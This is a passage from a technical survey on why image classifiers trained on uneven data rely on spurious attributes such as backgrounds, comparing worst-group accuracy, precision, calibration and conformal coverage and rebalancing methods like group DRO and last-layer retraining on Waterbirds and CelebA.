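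Choosing classifiers by worst-class accuracy instead of overall accuracy should help little when classes are equally common. Suppose two finch species each have 450 usually coloured and 50 unusually coloured birds, and a classifier makes the same mistakes on both species. Its accuracy is then the same on each, so its worst-class accuracy equals its overall accuracy. Choosing between such classifiers by either measure gives the same result, and neither measure shows that the mistakes fall on the unusually coloured birds.

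Choosing the best-scoring model also inflates its score. With 50 combinations of settings and 360 possible stopping points, Idrissi and colleagues had up to 18,000 candidates for each method on Waterbirds. The validation set has only about 130 waterbirds on land, so the winner's validation score partly reflects how well it happened to suit those images. Measuring its accuracy on separate test images removes this advantage. Yang and colleagues also report scores for models chosen on the test set itself, which remain inflated, and present them as the best each method could achieve. For standard training on CelebA, choosing this way gave 62.6%, compared with 57.6% when they chose by worst-class validation accuracy.

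### Precision

Worst-group accuracy measures how often the classifier correctly labels members of the group it does worst on. It does not show how often a given answer, such as "blond", is correct, which is what precision measures.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs includes 150 of blond people. A classifier correctly labels 130 of the 150 as blond but also gives that label to 40 other photographs, so its precision is 130/170, or 76%. If the developer lowers the score required for the label, the classifier might find 143 of the 150 but wrongly label 83 others. It would then miss seven blond people instead of 20, but its precision would fall to 143/226, or 63%.

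Something similar seems to happen on CelebA. Yang and colleagues compare models by worst-class precision, the lowest precision among the classes, and find that it tends to fall as worst-group accuracy rises. They describe the trade-off as fundamental. Their detailed results suggest that it depends on the dataset, as one can see by comparing standard training with a method that retrains the last layer on group-balanced data:

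| | CelebA, standard | CelebA, last layer retrained | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95.1% | 91.9% | 84.1% | 92.3% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 62.6% | 90.4% | 69.1% | 91.0% |
| Worst-class precision | 76.4% | 63.2% | 60.7% | 77.5% |
| Calibration error | 3.3 | 8.9 | 12.9 | 7.1 |

On CelebA, retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points and lowered precision by 13. On Waterbirds, both improved.

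The makeup of the test set helps explain the difference. Landbirds on water are 39% of the Waterbirds test set, and the invented classifier above mislabels 25% of them as waterbirds. These errors account for nearly all of its false positives for waterbirds. A classifier that relies less on the background will make fewer of them and recognise more waterbirds on land, so precision and worst-group accuracy rise together. In CelebA, most people are not blond, and a classifier that recognises more of the blond people also tends to mislabel more of the others as blond.

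A classifier's precision also changes with the mix of images it is tested on. The invented classifier's precision for waterbirds is 63% on the test set, but would be 93% in a collection with the training proportions, where landbirds are rarely on water. A group's accuracy does not depend on how common the other groups are, which is an advantage of reporting accuracy by group. But a user who wants to know how often the label "waterbird" is correct needs the precision for the mix of images they expect to see.

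### Calibration

Most classifiers also give a probability with each answer. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. To measure this, researchers sort the test images into bins by the probability of the predicted class and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

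Here $n_b$ is the number of images in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the accuracy on them and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average predicted probability. In the results above, retraining the last layer made calibration worse on CelebA and better on Waterbirds, the same pattern as for precision.

Calibration error is an average over all images, so, like overall accuracy, it can hide poor performance on one group. Suppose a classifier assigns 97% probability to every answer and is right on 60% of waterbirds on land and 97.4% of other birds. If the groups appear in the same proportions as in the training set, it is right on 97.0% of all birds, so its calibration error is almost zero. But it is overconfident by 37 percentage points on waterbirds on land.

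### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction, a method for expressing uncertainty, has the same weakness. The classifier returns a set of labels instead of one, and the developer chooses how often the set should contain the correct label, for example 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of images whose set does contain the correct label.

The method needs a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ looks wrong for image $x$, such as one minus the probability the model gives it. The developer computes the score of the correct label for each image in a separate calibration set, then finds the threshold $\hat q$ that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new image, the prediction set is

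$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}$$

If new images resemble the calibration images, the prediction set will contain the correct label about 90% of the time. That guarantee applies to all images together, not to any particular group.

In November 2026, Octadion and colleagues reported that coverage can differ greatly between groups. They used standard training to fit a last layer on CLIP features, and adjusted the mix of evaluation images so that waterbirds on land made up 2.5%. The prediction sets contained the correct label for 89% of all test images, but for only 51% of waterbirds on land.

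A formula from the paper explains how both can be true. Let $\pi$ be the worst group's share of the calibration images:

$$0.90 - \text{cov}_{\text{worst}} = (1-\pi)\,\big(\text{cov}_{\text{rest}} - \text{cov}_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

When the worst group makes up a fraction $\pi = 0.025$ of the images and has 51% coverage, the other images need only 91% coverage for overall coverage to reach 90%. The threshold therefore depends almost entirely on the common groups.

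This was the largest failure among eight combinations of dataset and network. With features from three other networks, the worst-group coverage of standard training ranged from 56% to 82% on Waterbirds and from 80% to 82% on CelebA. Scarcity doesn't fully explain low coverage, because blond men had the lowest coverage in two of the CelebA experiments even though the researchers had adjusted the proportions to make them 47.5% of the calibration images.

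With the CLIP features, using a separate threshold for each group raised coverage of waterbirds on land from 51% to 85% without changing the network. A label enters the prediction set if its score is below the threshold for the group defined by that label and the image's background. For a bird on land, the score for "waterbird" is compared with the threshold for waterbirds on land. The method therefore requires the background to be known or predicted.

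Part of the remaining gap from 90% comes from the bias of taking a minimum. The average coverage over the four groups was close to 90%. In a simulation of the Waterbirds experiments, a method with exactly the right coverage in every group had an average worst-group coverage of 87.0%, compared with the measured 86.6%.

As coverage rose, the average prediction set for the worst group grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. Since the task has only two labels, at least 28% of those sets must contain both, which gives the user no information about the bird. A classifier that always returned both labels would have perfect coverage, so readers need to consider coverage together with set size.

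When all groups share one threshold, worst-group accuracy is still a useful guide to which training method will have a small coverage shortfall. Octadion and colleagues compared five ways of training the last layer, and in seven of their eight settings the method with the highest worst-group accuracy had a coverage shortfall close to the smallest of the five. Worst-group accuracy is a poor guide to the level of coverage, which depends far more on the thresholds. Worst-group coverage differed between training methods by up to 36 points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds.

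### Equalised odds and levelling down

Researchers who study fairness often use a related criterion called equalised odds. It requires that, among images of the same true class, the classifier's answers do not depend on the attribute:

$$P(\hat y = k \mid y, a) = P(\hat y = k \mid y, a') \quad \text{for all } k,\, y,\, a,\, a'$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class, and $a$ and $a'$ are two values of the attribute. With two classes, the condition requires equal accuracy across attribute values within each class. For example, the classifier must recognise waterbirds equally often on land and on water, and must do the same for landbirds. With more classes, each kind of mistake must also be equally frequent across attribute values.

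Departure from equalised odds is closely related to worst-group accuracy because both are calculated from the same numbers. Yang and colleagues point out that worst-group accuracy is the lowest recall (the share of a class that the classifier recognises) once each class is split by attribute. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023) uses departure from equalised odds to judge classifiers trained to be fair, and worst-group accuracy to judge classifiers trained to resist spurious features.

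But equalised odds compares accuracies with one another, while worst-group accuracy depends on how high the lowest one is. Three invented classifiers show how far the two can diverge:

| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Worst group | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 99% | 75% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 39 points |
| Classifier 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
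| Classifier 3 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 25 points |

Classifiers 2 and 3 both satisfy equalised odds, although classifier 3 is much less accurate on waterbirds than on landbirds. Classifier 2 has no gap of any kind, but it is no better than classifier 1 for any group and much worse for three of them. This illustrates what philosophers call the levelling-down objection, that under a rule based only on inequality, making the better-off worse off counts as progress even if nobody gains.

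A method can narrow the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy while lowering both. Yang and colleagues tested Learning from Failure, which trains one network to pick up biases and a second to correct for them, on MetaShift. Compared with standard training, overall accuracy fell from 91.3% to 80.2% and worst-group accuracy from 82.6% to 73.1%. The gap shrank from 8.7 to 7.1 points, so reporting only the gap could have made this look like an improvement.

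Worst-group accuracy avoids this mistake, because lowering accuracy on other groups can never raise it. However, it reflects only the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group. A change that raised one group from 60% to 61% and lowered all the others from 99% to 61% would count as an improvement.

Sagawa and colleagues found a milder form of this trade-off when they changed group DRO to put more emphasis on small groups. The change raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they strengthened the adjustment further, accuracy on the small groups exceeded accuracy on the large ones.

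In 1,000 photographs with the same mix of groups as the training data, the classifier with the milder adjustment would make about 29 more mistakes. Only 12 of the photographs would show waterbirds on land, and it would get at most two more of those right. The adjustment is worthwhile if waterbirds on land will be much more common where people use the classifier, or if mistakes on them are especially harmful. Otherwise, the classifier with the lower worst-group accuracy is the better choice.

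## Why training on uneven data produces a gap

The Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues tested had fitted all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was only 60.0%. The usual explanation combines a shortcut with memorisation:

1. Standard training looks for a low average loss.
2. An attribute, such as the background, predicts the class for most training images.
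3. A network learns the attribute more easily than the core feature.
4. The network is large enough to memorise the few images that the attribute gets wrong.
5. It can therefore fit every training image while relying on the attribute, and it fails on new images from the minority groups.

A classifier memorises an image when it fits the label using details found only in that image, such as the exact pattern of leaves behind a bird. These details don't help it classify other images.

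### The argument applied to Waterbirds

A rule that classifies birds as landbirds or waterbirds by background alone is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. The 240 it gets wrong are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network that followed this rule and memorised the 240 exceptions would have perfect training accuracy but would be right on only half the test images.

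Training could lead a classifier to rely on the background because doing so lowers the loss. A classifier that uses only the overall share of waterbirds, 23% of the images, has an average loss of 0.54 at best. Using the background as well lowers this to 0.17, before the classifier has learned anything about birds. The 240 images whose background does not match the bird are then 5% of the total but account for 72% of the remaining loss, so standard training does not ignore them. The gap depends on whether the network reduces their loss by learning what waterbirds look like or by memorising those images.

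A rule based only on the bird would have to be more than 95% accurate on the training images to make fewer errors than a rule based only on the background. Even a rule that classified every bird correctly would probably fail to match about 70 of the training labels, because of the mislabelled towhees and meadowlarks.

The argument describes a tendency to rely on the background. A network that used only the background would get every waterbird on land wrong, so one that gets 60% of its worst group right has also learned some features of the birds.

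### Larger models and the minority groups

If memorisation contributes to the gap, a model with more capacity to memorise should do worse on minority groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested this by varying the size of the model. They did not use standard training. They upweighted the minority groups, dividing each image's loss by its group's share $\hat p_g$ of the training set:

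$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat p_{g(i)}}\, \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

All four groups then count equally, so a rule that reads only the background no longer achieves a low loss.

| Data | Model | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, models that fit all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet-10 of varying width | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | Linear classifier on random features | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
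| Simulation | Linear classifier on random features | 28.5% | About 55% |

For Waterbirds, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to up to 10,000 random combinations of the output of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. The best small model used 90 combinations. In all three cases, as the model grew, average error fell but worst-group error rose.

With standard training, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. The study therefore explains why upweighting fails in large models better than it explains the original gap. A small model trained in the standard way fails on minority groups without memorising, because it can reach a low average loss using the background alone.

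The simulation makes the mechanism easier to see. It has 3,000 training points, 90% of them in the majority groups. Each point has 100 numbers that carry the class $y$ and 100 that carry the attribute $a$, where $y$ and $a$ are each $+1$ or $-1$:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\, \sigma^2_{\text{core}} I), \qquad x_{\text{attr}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\, \sigma^2_{\text{attr}} I)$$

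The ratio $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}/\sigma^2_{\text{attr}}$ measures how much clearer the attribute is than the core feature, and it starts at 100. Averaging the core numbers gives the right class only 84% of the time, while averaging the attribute numbers almost always gives the right attribute. A model that relies on the attribute therefore has 300 points left to memorise, compared with about 480 if it relies on the core feature.

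Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues then changed the data in three ways:

- **Balanced groups:** the attribute rule now has 1,500 exceptions. Large models had lower worst-group error than all the small ones.
- **A noisier attribute:** the harm from model size shrank as the attribute became harder to read. Large models did worse than small ones only when the ratio was at least 1.
- **No attribute signal:** with the attribute numbers replaced by pure noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

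In the simulation, larger models were harmful only when the groups were uneven and the attribute was informative.

### The cost of memorising

An overparameterised model can fit the training data in many ways, so the training procedure determines which one it ends up with. For a linear classifier with the usual logistic loss, gradient descent (training in small downhill steps) approaches the classifier with the smallest weights that still gives every training point a margin of at least 1:

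$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

The margin $y_i(w \cdot x_i)$ measures how far a point's score lies on the correct side of zero. The solution is the max-margin classifier. Upweighting does not appear in the conditions that define this solution, so it does not change the solution, which is why it fails in large models.

For their proof, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues use a simpler model with one core number, one attribute number and many noise numbers per point. With enough noise numbers, the classifier can correct the score of one point with almost no effect on the others. The size of the weights is then approximately

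$$\lVert w\rVert^2 \approx w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{attr}}^2 + \frac{1}{L}\sum_i \max(0,\, 1-m_i)^2$$

where $m_i$ is the margin from the core feature and attribute alone, and $L$ is the squared length of a point's noise. The sum is the cost of memorising.

Suppose there are 3,000 points, including 300 exceptions, with a noise-free attribute and a core feature that is right 84% of the time. With a weight of 1 on the attribute alone, ordinary points have a margin of 1 and need no correction. Each exception has a margin of −1 and needs a correction of 2, which adds 4 to the sum of squared corrections, for a total of 1,200. With the core feature alone, the sum is about 1,390 even at the best weight, because many points in every group need some correction. If the groups were balanced, the sum would still be about 1,390 with the core feature, but at least 3,000 with the attribute.

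Under the theorem's conditions, a large enough model will, with high probability, have a worst-group error of at least two thirds. Without noise numbers that it can use to memorise training points, the upweighted classifier has an error below a quarter. But the conditions are extreme. At most one training point in 2,001 may be an exception and there must be at least 100 exceptions, so the training set needs more than 200,000 points. In Waterbirds, about one image in 20 is an exception, so the simulation is more relevant evidence than the proof for data like that.

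### A perfect core feature

In the simulation, the core feature is much noisier than the attribute. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be true of photographs. For example, hair colour determines whether someone is blond, so a classifier could in principle ignore gender.

A model can rely on the attribute even when another feature always gives the correct class. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples in which the core feature always gave the correct class. The attribute matched the class only 90% of the time, but its values were ten times larger than the core feature's. The classifier fitted all the training examples. On new examples, it was about 90% accurate where the attribute matched the class and about 30% accurate elsewhere. The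 classifier had only 300 weights, so relying on the attribute did not require more parameters than examples.

Their explanation also involves small weights, because an attribute with large values needs only a small weight to affect the score. The classifier can then use random noise in the inputs to fit the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that a classifier with the same margin on every training example, rather than a margin of at least 1, would use only the core feature. They also designed losses that discourage very large margins, and these losses reduced reliance on the attribute in tests on images and text.

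Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that large attribute values alone are not enough to make a classifier rely on the attribute. If the data consist of four points, one for each combination of class and attribute, the max-margin classifier ignores the attribute. They trace the failure in larger datasets to two causes. First, separating many varied images by their core features takes larger weights than separating a few, so a classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the attribute for the majority. Second, gradient descent relies on the attribute early in training and may take extremely long to undo this. They prove that when neither cause is present, linear classifiers do not rely on the attribute in tasks where the core feature predicts the class perfectly and is easy to use.

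These models have a built-in assumption that the attribute is easier to learn. Puli and colleagues multiply it by 10, and Idrissi and colleagues by 4 in a similar example. Evidence that the attribute is also easier to learn in images has to come from elsewhere, such as the SpuCoSun comparison of uniform and varied objects.

### When a model cannot memorise

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of a simple dataset. In one, the examples have no individual noise. A linear model first learns the attribute, then shifts to the core feature as it fits the exceptions, and ends up accurate on new minority examples. In the other, each example has its own noise. The model uses that noise to memorise the exceptions, and once the loss is close to zero, further training does not shift it to the core feature.

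Limiting a real network's ability to memorise had the opposite effect. Sagawa and colleagues did this on Waterbirds in two ways, with a strong penalty on large parameters and by stopping after one pass through the images:

| Standard training | Worst-group accuracy, training images | Worst-group accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% |
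| One pass | 7.1% | 6.7% |

The two results are compatible. The model without individual noise still has to fit the exceptions, and it can do so only by using the core feature. The restricted networks do not fit the exceptions, which raises average loss only slightly because there are so few. A gap can therefore arise without memorisation. When the researchers combined the strong penalty with group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 97.5% in training and 84.6% in testing. Preventing memorisation seems to help only if the training method also gives the minority groups enough weight.

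Bayat and colleagues also looked for memorisation in trained networks by estimating self-influence, which is how much the probability of an image's correct label would fall if that image were missing from the training set. On Waterbirds, minority images had higher scores than majority ones. Memorisation would produce this difference, but removing an image of any rare kind should have a large effect, even if the network had learned something useful from it.

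*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of switching off up to three channels in a ResNet-50, chosen because they had the largest weights or the greatest effect on a group's loss. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points in the minority groups and by about 2 in the majority groups. But the network had fitted only 47.8% of the training landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, so it had not memorised these groups. Many minority images may instead have been close to the decision boundary, where any disturbance can change the predicted class.

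*FairDropout* (2025) reports that it took fewer switched-off neurons to change the prediction for a minority image than for other images. Switching off the neurons that mattered most to a minority image also lowered worst-group training accuracy less than switching off those that mattered to other images. The second result is better evidence of memorisation because it suggests that the network uses these neurons for individual images rather than for the whole group.

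### Why discarding majority images can help

A model that relies on the core feature has to memorise a lot, mainly because there are so many majority images to fit, which suggests one reason why discarding majority images might help. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) proposes another, based on the most extreme images in each group.

The max-margin boundary depends only on the points closest to the other class. If a feature follows a bell curve, the most extreme of 3,498 images is typically about 3.6 standard deviations from the average, compared with 2.3 for the most extreme of 56. Large groups therefore extend further towards the other class than small ones. When the attribute is correlated with the class, this tilts the boundary so that the classifier relies more on the attribute. Discarding majority images until the groups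 are equal in size removes the tilt.

The effect depends on how the feature is distributed. If it is spread evenly between two limits, large and small groups both have examples close to those limits, and the tilt disappears as the dataset grows. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that when the feature follows a bell curve and the groups are sufficiently unequal in size, standard training approaches the classifier that would be ideal if the minority groups did not exist.

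Chaudhuri and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and retrained its last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The improvement was similar when they reduced the 2,048 features to four, too few for a linear layer to memorise thousands of individual images. This seems to favour the explanation based on extremes, but the feature extractor had already trained on all the images and may have memorised some of them. The features did have tails, as the theory requires, but the researchers conclude only that the effect of extremes might contribute to the gap.

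### Regularisation and simple attributes

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse standard training without upweighting. Their models predict a number instead of a class. To measure reliance on the attribute, they keep an image's attribute, replace its core feature with one from an unrelated image, $\tilde x_{\text{core}}$, and calculate how closely the output still follows the original label:

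$$C = \text{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x_{\text{core}}, a),\, y\big)$$

For example, researchers might replace a boat on blue water with a truck. If the model still tends to predict "boat", it is using the background.

In linear regression with more examples than input features and no penalty on large weights, $C$ is zero on average. Adding a penalty makes it positive. Suppose the label equals the core feature, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the attribute. Without a penalty, the model puts a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the attribute. With an effective penalty of 0.1, the weights become 0.73 and 0.23, because splitting the weight between the two features reduces the sum of squared weights. $C$ is then about 0.20.

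Models rely more on an attribute when it is simple, which in this analysis means that most of its variation lies in a few strong directions, as it would for a uniform blue background. Doubling the spread of the attribute in the example above raises $C$ to about 0.26. Bombari and Mondelli also tested this on photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10. When they processed the backgrounds to spread their variation more evenly, the models relied less on the backgrounds.

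They prove, under some conditions on the data, that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where increasing the penalty still increases $C$. A developer who tunes the penalty for average performance will therefore get a model that relies on the attribute. If new images have the same mix as the training data, this reliance improves predictions.

Overparameterised models rely on the attribute even without a penalty. Bombari and Mondelli show that a very large random-features model behaves like a linear model with a penalty, even when its own penalty is zero. This could explain why real networks rely on attributes under ordinary settings, though the proof covers only models whose features are random and fixed.

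With standard training on Waterbirds, a strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy, as the 2025 analysis would suggest. In the 2020 study, a strong penalty reduced the worst-group error of large models, but those models used upweighting, so the penalty mainly prevented memorisation.

### Rare attributes unrelated to the class

In the second set of invented birds, both species have 450 yellow birds and 50 blue ones. Because the mix of colours is the same, colour is useless as a shortcut and the most extreme birds do not tilt the boundary. The explanations above therefore do not account for a gap in this set.

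If blue birds still do worse, the likely reason is that the network has too few examples of them. Sagawa and colleagues use a rule of thumb for how much higher the loss on a group will be in testing than in training:

$$\text{test loss}_g - \text{training loss}_g \approx \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the model (not the covariance above). The rule predicts a difference three times as large for 50 training images of blue birds as for 450 of yellow ones.

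On Waterbirds, with group DRO and a strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. That is a ratio of about 15, while the rule predicts about 8, although the rule applies to loss, not accuracy. The larger ratio may also reflect some remaining reliance on the background, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity.

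The rule treats each group as if the network learned it separately, which probably exaggerates the problem when the groups have similar features. Scarcity matters more if blue plumage changes how the bill looks, for example by hiding its outline. The network might then memorise the blue birds in the training set, which could widen the gap even without a shortcut.

In the simulations of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, changing the majority fraction changes both the size of the minority groups and the strength of the correlation. The two invented bird sets avoid this confound because both contain 50 blue birds of species A. If a network did worse on new blue birds of species A after training on the first set than on the second, the number of those birds in the training set could not explain the difference.

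## What rebalancing shows about the cause

Rebalancing can also separate the effect of scarcity from that of correlation. If a developer trims the first invented bird set to 50 birds per group, colour no longer predicts species, but the number of blue birds of species A stays the same. Any improvement in accuracy on those birds must then have a cause other than their number.

Researchers usually rebalance data to get a better classifier, but their results also serve as tests of this kind.

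### Three ways to rebalance

Group subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest before training. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the 4,795 training images. On CelebA, it leaves 5,548 images, about 3.4% of the training set.

**Group reweighting** keeps all the images but draws from each group equally often. One pass through Waterbirds draws each image of a waterbird on land about 21 times, but makes only about a third as many draws from landbirds on land as there are images in that group. On average, this has the same effect as the upweighted loss described earlier.

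**Group DRO** changes the weights during training. Sagawa and colleagues look for the model whose worst group loss is smallest:

$$\min_{f}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Their algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$, with all the weights adding up to 1. After each batch it raises the weights of the groups with high loss, then takes a training step using the new weights:

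$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta_q L_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla_\theta L_g$$

Here $L_g$ is the current loss on group $g$, $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, and $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are the two step sizes. Suppose four groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2. With $\eta_q = 0.1$, one update raises the last group's weight from 25% to 27%. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates would raise it to 49%. As the network improves on that group, the weight shifts to whichever group now has the highest loss.

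Fixed weights cannot always produce the model with the lowest worst-case loss. In a simplified version of a counterexample from Sagawa and colleagues, a developer chooses among three models for two images. The first model has a loss of 0.6 on both images. The second has a loss of 0 on the first image and 1 on the second, and the third has the reverse. The first model has the lowest worst-case loss, but whatever the weights, one of the other two has a weighted average loss of 0.5 or less. Reweighting therefore never selects the first model.

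### Group DRO with and without memorisation

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with standard training under three regimes. The figures are worst-group test accuracies.

| Regime | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
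| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" concludes that group DRO does not help a network that has fitted every training image. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, a model that is optimal for the average is also optimal for the worst group, so changing the group weights has almost no effect. The results on CelebA and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, fit this explanation. The Waterbirds results do not, because group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points there even after full training. The group weights may have influenced which features the network learned before the losses approached zero.

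With early stopping on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.0% for group DRO and 6.7% for standard training. Both networks started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and had the same 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so a lack of minority images cannot explain the low score. It reflects the groups that standard training favours early on. However, the 79-point difference greatly overstates the benefit to a developer, because nobody would choose a standard model stopped so early. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods by worst-group validation accuracy, standard training reached 63.7% and group DRO reached 91.4%.

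### Plain balancing

Idrissi and colleagues tuned all the methods more thoroughly and found a much smaller average difference across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and a set of online comments.

| Method | Attribute labels in training | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 73.5% |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 69.6% |
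| Class reweighting | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 80.5% |

Group subsampling averages 1.7 points below group DRO, entirely because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. A pass takes about 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 with group DRO.

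The Waterbirds result is the most informative about the cause. A network trained on 224 of the 4,795 training images did better on its worst group than one trained on all of them, so the majority images that subsampling removed must have been doing some harm. But the improvement over well-tuned standard training is only 3.6 points, and the remaining errors may well come from scarcity or from the mislabelled birds.

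Class subsampling can backfire because it balances the classes but not the backgrounds within them. On Waterbirds, it cuts the number of landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113. This keeps only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, which were already a minority group, and the background still predicts the class well.

Reweighting works only if training stops before the network has memorised the minority images. When Idrissi and colleagues did not allow early stopping or strong regularisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for group subsampling. This agrees with the max-margin analysis, in which reweighting images does not change the final classifier but removing them can.

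They also suggest that reweighting with early stopping is partly a form of subsampling. Their best reweighted model on Waterbirds stopped after three passes. By then the sampler would have drawn each waterbird on land about 64 times, but more than a third of the landbirds on land would never have come up. (For CelebA, they state that the network has met 44% of the majority images after three passes. Their formula gives that figure for one pass and about 83% for three.)

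MultiNLI is the main exception to the success of plain balancing. The task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never". Group DRO reached 78.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 69.6% for group reweighting and 67.6% for standard training. Only about 7% of the training examples contain a negation word, so relying on it helps a classifier little. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation because it leaves the classifier much less data to learn other features from.

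### Retraining only the last layer

Balancing the whole training process changes both the features and the way the last layer combines them. To separate the two, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used a procedure called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network, then discard its last layer and freeze the feature extractor.
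2. Take labelled images that the network did not train on, and keep the same number from each group.
3. Compute the features of these images and fit a logistic regression classifier to them.
4. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets, average the weights, and use the result as the new last layer.

On Waterbirds the held-out images come from the validation set, which has 133 waterbirds on land. A balanced subset can therefore contain at most 532 images.

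Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% after standard training, but changed it only from 90.6% to 90.0% after group DRO with early stopping. If group DRO had taught the network to recognise waterbirds better, a last layer fitted to its features should have been more accurate than one fitted to the features from standard training. Izmailov and colleagues found the same pattern on all six of their datasets, where no robust training method beat standard training by more than one or two points after the last layer was retrained for both. They conclude that most of group DRO's advantage comes from better weighting of features that standard training also learns.

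In Pan and colleagues' theoretical model, removing the weight on colour raises accuracy on unusually coloured birds in the first invented bird set from 79% to 92%, without changing the features.

The additional minority images in the validation set probably account for at most a few points of the gain on Waterbirds, because Chaudhuri and colleagues saw a similar gain when they retrained the last layer on balanced training images.

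A more recent method also leaves the extractor frozen. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, start from the features of a small set of training images, 16 per class on Waterbirds. They fit the last layer to these features for a few steps and measure its loss on the hardest validation images, which are the 64 in each class with the highest loss. Then they adjust the 32 lists of features directly, so that the next last layer fitted to them will have a lower loss on the hard images:

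$$H \leftarrow H - \eta\, \nabla_H\, L_{\text{hard}}\big(W'(H)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the set of adjustable features, $W'(H)$ is the last layer fitted to them, and $\eta$ is the step size. With a ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.6% to 93.1% on Waterbirds and from 30.6% to 89.2% on a version of CelebA whose training set has equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. The method uses group labels only to choose between models, but it still depends on a validation set with many minority images, because those are the most likely to be hard. The Waterbirds score leaves little room for improvement because some landbirds are mislabelled as waterbirds.

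### Why balanced data did not repair the bird embeddings

Dullerud and colleagues removed most of the training photographs of 50 species and reached a different conclusion. An accuracy gap of 13.1 points remained after they fitted a new classifier to balanced data. If uneven data mainly causes bad weighting, the new classifier should have closed most of that gap.

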